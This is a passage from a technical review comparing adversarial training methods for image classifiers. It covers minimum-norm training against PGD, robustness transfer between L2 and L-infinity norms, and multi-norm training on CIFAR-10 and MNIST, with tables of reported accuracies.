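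In the model of Tsipras and others, more data would not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness, because the conflict is built into the data distribution. Tramèr and Boneh caution that such distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable. People can label most perturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a classifier could in principle be much more accurate and robust than today's networks.

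### Does minimum-norm training preserve clean accuracy?

Rony and colleagues reported 89.0% clean accuracy for their DDN-trained CIFAR-10 network and 87.3% for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. In both this comparison and the robustness one, the PGD-trained network had been trained against L-infinity attacks. The table shows the two norms separately.

| Training | Norm | Clean accuracy |
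|---|---|---|
| PGD, Robustness library | L2 | 90.8% |
| SuperDeepFool | L2 | 90.8% |
| DDN | L2 | 89.0% |
| PGD, Rice | L2 | 88.7% |
| MMA | L2 | 88.0% |
| PGD, Mądry | L-infinity | 87.1% |
| PGD, Robustness library | L-infinity | 87.0% |
| PGD, Rice | L-infinity | 85.3% |
| MMA | L-infinity | 84.4% |

The two networks from the Robustness library are both ResNet-50s trained with PGD, but the L2 network's clean accuracy is 3.8 points higher. This gap is more than twice DDN's lead over the Mądry network, so the choice of norm and budget could explain all of DDN's lead.

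Under L2, SuperDeepFool matches the clean accuracy of the better PGD network, and DDN is 0.3 points above the other PGD network. Neither is clearly more robust than the PGD networks at ε = 0.5. Under L-infinity, MMA has the lowest clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy, so it did not trade one for the other. However, its network is much smaller than the rest, and its maximum margin of 32/255 is the largest that Ding and colleagues tried.

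A better test is to hold the architecture fixed, as Ding and colleagues did under L2. At equal clean accuracy, MMA outperformed PGD training by perhaps 3 points at a test budget of 1. Minimum-norm training may therefore offer a slightly better trade-off at large budgets. At the usual budget, it is mostly at a different point on the same trade-off curve as PGD training.

### How the training cap affects clean accuracy

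Raising the training cap should reduce clean accuracy less than raising ε in PGD training. A larger ε moves every training example farther from its clean image, including examples that are already well past the decision boundary. Fitting those examples can require the network to lose features it needs for clean images. A larger cap changes only the examples of images whose margins exceed the old cap, so an image with a margin of 0.3 gets the same example whether the cap is 1 or 2.6.

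The MMA results fit this explanation, since tripling the maximum margin under L2 lowered clean accuracy only about half as much as tripling the PGD budget. However, MMA drops the adversarial loss for images whose margins exceed the maximum, so the maximum is not quite a cap.

The evidence for DDN and SuperDeepFool is weaker. The SuperDeepFool network has higher clean accuracy despite its larger cap, but the two recipes also differ in other ways, and neither paper reports how clean accuracy changes when only the cap changes.

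### Do networks trained for L2 resist L-infinity attacks?

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also ran AutoAttack under L-infinity on both networks, with 1,000 test images at each budget:

| ε | DDN training | SuperDeepFool training | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/255 | 45.0% | 47.5% | 2.5 |
| 8/255 | 29.6% | 38.1% | 8.5 |
| 10/255 | 17.6% | 25.4% | 7.8 |

The lead at 6/255 is about one standard error and could be due to chance. The leads at 8/255 and 10/255 are about four standard errors, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain them.

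Comparing networks that differ only in their training norm helps in judging these scores. Scionis and colleagues tested two such pairs with AutoAttack, also on 1,000 images. One pair comes from the Robustness library, and the other is two ResNet-18s trained with HAT, the method that limits excessive margins.

| Network | Trained for | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness library | L2 | 29.6% | 70.3% |
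| Robustness library | L-infinity | 51.0% | 59.3% |
| HAT | L2 | 44.1% | 77.1% |
| HAT | L-infinity | 57.6% | 65.7% |

The DDN network has the same L-infinity accuracy as the PGD network trained for L2, so nothing suggests that DDN training carries over better than PGD training. The SuperDeepFool network does better than both. It comes within about 3 points of the MMA network's 41.4%, even though the MMA network was trained for L-infinity, but it is 13 points below the Robustness library's L-infinity network.

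Robustness also carries over unevenly between norms. Training for L-infinity instead of L2 lowers the L2 test result by about 11 points in both pairs. Training for L2 instead of L-infinity lowers the L-infinity test result by 21 points in one pair and 13.5 in the other.

### When should robustness carry over?

Robustness to one set of perturbations guarantees robustness to any set inside it. On CIFAR-10, an L2 ball needs a radius of at least 1.74 to contain the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, but the usual L2 budget is only 0.5. In the other direction, robustness to L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255 guarantees robustness only to L2 perturbations of up to 0.031.

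Between these limits, the result depends on the network. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the distance to the boundary is the score divided by the dual norm of the weights, so the two margins have a simple ratio:

$$\frac{\text{L2 margin}}{\text{L-infinity margin}} = \frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}$$

With 3,072 weights, this ratio lies between 1, when only one weight is nonzero, and 55.4, when all have the same size. If the weights are normally distributed around zero, it is about 44. An L-infinity margin of 8/255 then corresponds to an L2 margin of 1.39, almost three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. An L2 margin of 0.5 corresponds to an L-infinity margin of 2.9/255.

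This helps explain the uneven results. For a classifier that spreads its weight over many pixels, the usual L-infinity budget is a much harder test than the usual L2 budget, so L-infinity training improves L2 robustness more than L2 training improves L-infinity robustness. The exception is a classifier that relies on few pixels. With 100 equal weights and the rest zero, the ratio is 10, and an L-infinity margin of 8/255 gives an L2 margin of only 0.31.

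Measurements on real attacks are consistent with this. In *Not So Robust after All*, Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2024) ran PGD on ResNet-50s for CIFAR-10 and computed the ratio of L2 to L-infinity norm for every successful perturbation. With an L-infinity budget of 0.03, the ratios on the L2-trained network ranged from 45.8 to 55.4, so the perturbations had L2 norms of about 1.4 to 1.7. This is well beyond what training with an L2 budget of 0.5 covers.

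By contrast, successful L2 attacks on the L-infinity-trained network had ratios between 1.6 and 7.3 at a budget of 0.25. If such a perturbation uses its whole budget, at least one pixel value changes by 0.034 or more, which is 8.7/255. The attacks succeeded by concentrating the change on a few values and exceeding the 8/255 that this network's training covered.

Matching the two budgets makes the difference much smaller. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes at several budgets in each norm. They compared L2 budgets from 300 to 4,800 with L-infinity budgets from 1 to 16, on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Each L2 budget is 300 times its L-infinity counterpart, close to the 310 that normally distributed weights would give for images of that size. On CIFAR-10, the usual L2 budget is only 16 times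 the L-infinity one.

With these matched budgets, L2 training was only slightly worse than L-infinity training against L-infinity attacks, and better against all the other attacks. These included L1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes, and elastic deformations, which bend the image. Kang and colleagues used attacks aimed at a random wrong class, which are weaker than AutoAttack, so the accuracies are probably too high.

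### Does the larger cap explain SuperDeepFool's lead?

The cap is a plausible explanation for geometric reasons. DDN training never uses a perturbation with an L2 norm above 1, while an L-infinity margin of 8/255 typically corresponds to an L2 margin of about 1.39. SuperDeepFool's cap of 2.6 allows perturbations of that length, and it exceeds 1.74, the largest L2 norm possible within the 8/255 L-infinity ball. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured L2 margins above 1 for about half the test images on the SuperDeepFool network. For training images with margins that large, the two caps lead to different examples.

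SuperDeepFool's wider L2 margins are more than enough to account for its lead under L-infinity attacks. The average L2 margin is 27% larger on the SuperDeepFool network than on the DDN network. If every L-infinity margin were also 27% larger, SuperDeepFool's accuracy at 8/255 would equal DDN's at 6.3/255, which is about 43% by linear interpolation. The measured accuracy is lower, at 38.1%, so we need not assume that training on SuperDeepFool examples gives extra protection specific to L-infinity attacks.

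Kang and colleagues' results suggest that the cap widened the margins, since their largest L2 training budget gave good protection against strong attacks of every type they tried. But as with the L2 results, no test separates the effect of the cap from that of the longer training or the attack itself.

### When robustness in one norm rules out another

Larger budgets cannot always solve the problem, because robustness to different perturbations can require different features. Tramèr and Boneh prove this with the same model of strong and weak features. The table shows the perturbation size needed to reverse each kind of feature in the earlier example, with 3,072 weak features.

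| Norm | To reverse the strong feature | To reverse all the weak features |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 222 |
| L2 | 2 | 4 |
| L-infinity | 2 | 0.072 |

An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.072 can reverse only the weak features, while an L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature but hardly affects the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh show that no classifier can have an average error below 50% against these two attackers, which is no better than always guessing the same class.

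This is because the two attackers can produce identical inputs from opposite classes. The L-infinity attacker starts with a positive input and makes its weak features lean negative. The L1 attacker starts with a negative input and reverses its strong feature. Both end up with the same distribution of inputs, so any label that is right for one attacker's input is wrong for the other's.

The theorem extends to other pairs of dual norms but not to L2, which is its own dual. As the number of weak features grows, the perturbation size needed to reverse them increases under L1, decreases under L-infinity, and stays at 4 under L2. Whether L2 and L-infinity conflict in this model therefore depends on the L2 budget. With an L2 budget below 1, a classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps 90% accuracy against both attackers. At 2, the L2 attacker can reverse the strong feature, and by the same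 argument, no useful classifier exists.

### Training against several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh also tried to train networks that resist several kinds of attack. For every training image, they generated one adversarial example per attack type. Their "max" strategy trains on the example with the highest loss, and their "avg" strategy trains on all of them. The computation needed to generate the examples grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

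The MNIST budgets were 0.3 for L-infinity, 10 for L1 and 2 for L2. The last column gives the share of 1,000 test images that withstood attacks in all three norms.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All, "avg" | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
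| All, "max" | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

The best network reached 52.4% against all three norms and lost more than a percentage point of clean accuracy. If the norms did not conflict, one network could reach 71.8% against all three, the lowest of the scores from training on each norm separately.

Gradient masking made this result worse. Most MNIST pixels are zero, and the L-infinity-trained network learned filters that ignore pixel values below about 0.3. An L2 attacker can raise a few pixels above that threshold, but the filters have zero gradient below it, so PGD has no gradient to follow toward these perturbations. Gradient-free attacks found them. The networks trained on all three norms learned the same kind of filter, so PGD overestimated their L1 and L2 robustness.

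This also means that the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is probably much weaker under L2 than the earlier comparison with DDN training suggested. Rony and colleagues measured 38.6% accuracy for it at an L2 budget of 2, but they used only gradient-based attacks. Tramèr and Boneh trained the same architecture for L-infinity and found 11.3% accuracy at that budget.

The conflict was milder on CIFAR-10, where Tramèr and Boneh combined L-infinity attacks at 4/255 with L1 attacks at 2000/255 (about 7.8). A network trained only against the L-infinity attack reached 71.0% accuracy against it, and one trained only against the L1 attack reached 66.2%. The "max" network reached 61.1% against both attacks together, about 5 points below the 66.2% possible without a conflict. Its clean accuracy was 91.2%, between those of the other two networks. It classified all its training examples correctly,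 so some of the shortfall comes from poor generalisation, which more data might reduce.

Later results suggest that a good training method for one norm can beat training on several. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 network that Maini and others had trained for L1, L2 and L-infinity together. The table compares it with networks trained for a single norm. The L1 budget is 12, and the L2 and L-infinity budgets are the usual ones.

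| Network | Trained for | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini | all three | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |
| Jiang | L1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| HAT | L2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| HAT | L-infinity | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% |

The L2-trained HAT network beats the multi-norm network in all three tests. Extra data may partly explain this, since both HAT ResNet-18s on the L-infinity leaderboard used additional real or synthetic images. The L1-trained network also does at least as well as the multi-norm one in every test. Training for L-infinity gives the least balanced protection, with almost none against L1 attacks.

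Minimum-norm training would need a different way to combine norms, because the "max" strategy compares losses, and examples on the decision boundary all have similar losses whichever norm the attack minimises. A developer could instead divide each perturbation's size by the budget for its norm and train on the example with the smallest result. That would target the norm in which the image is most vulnerable.
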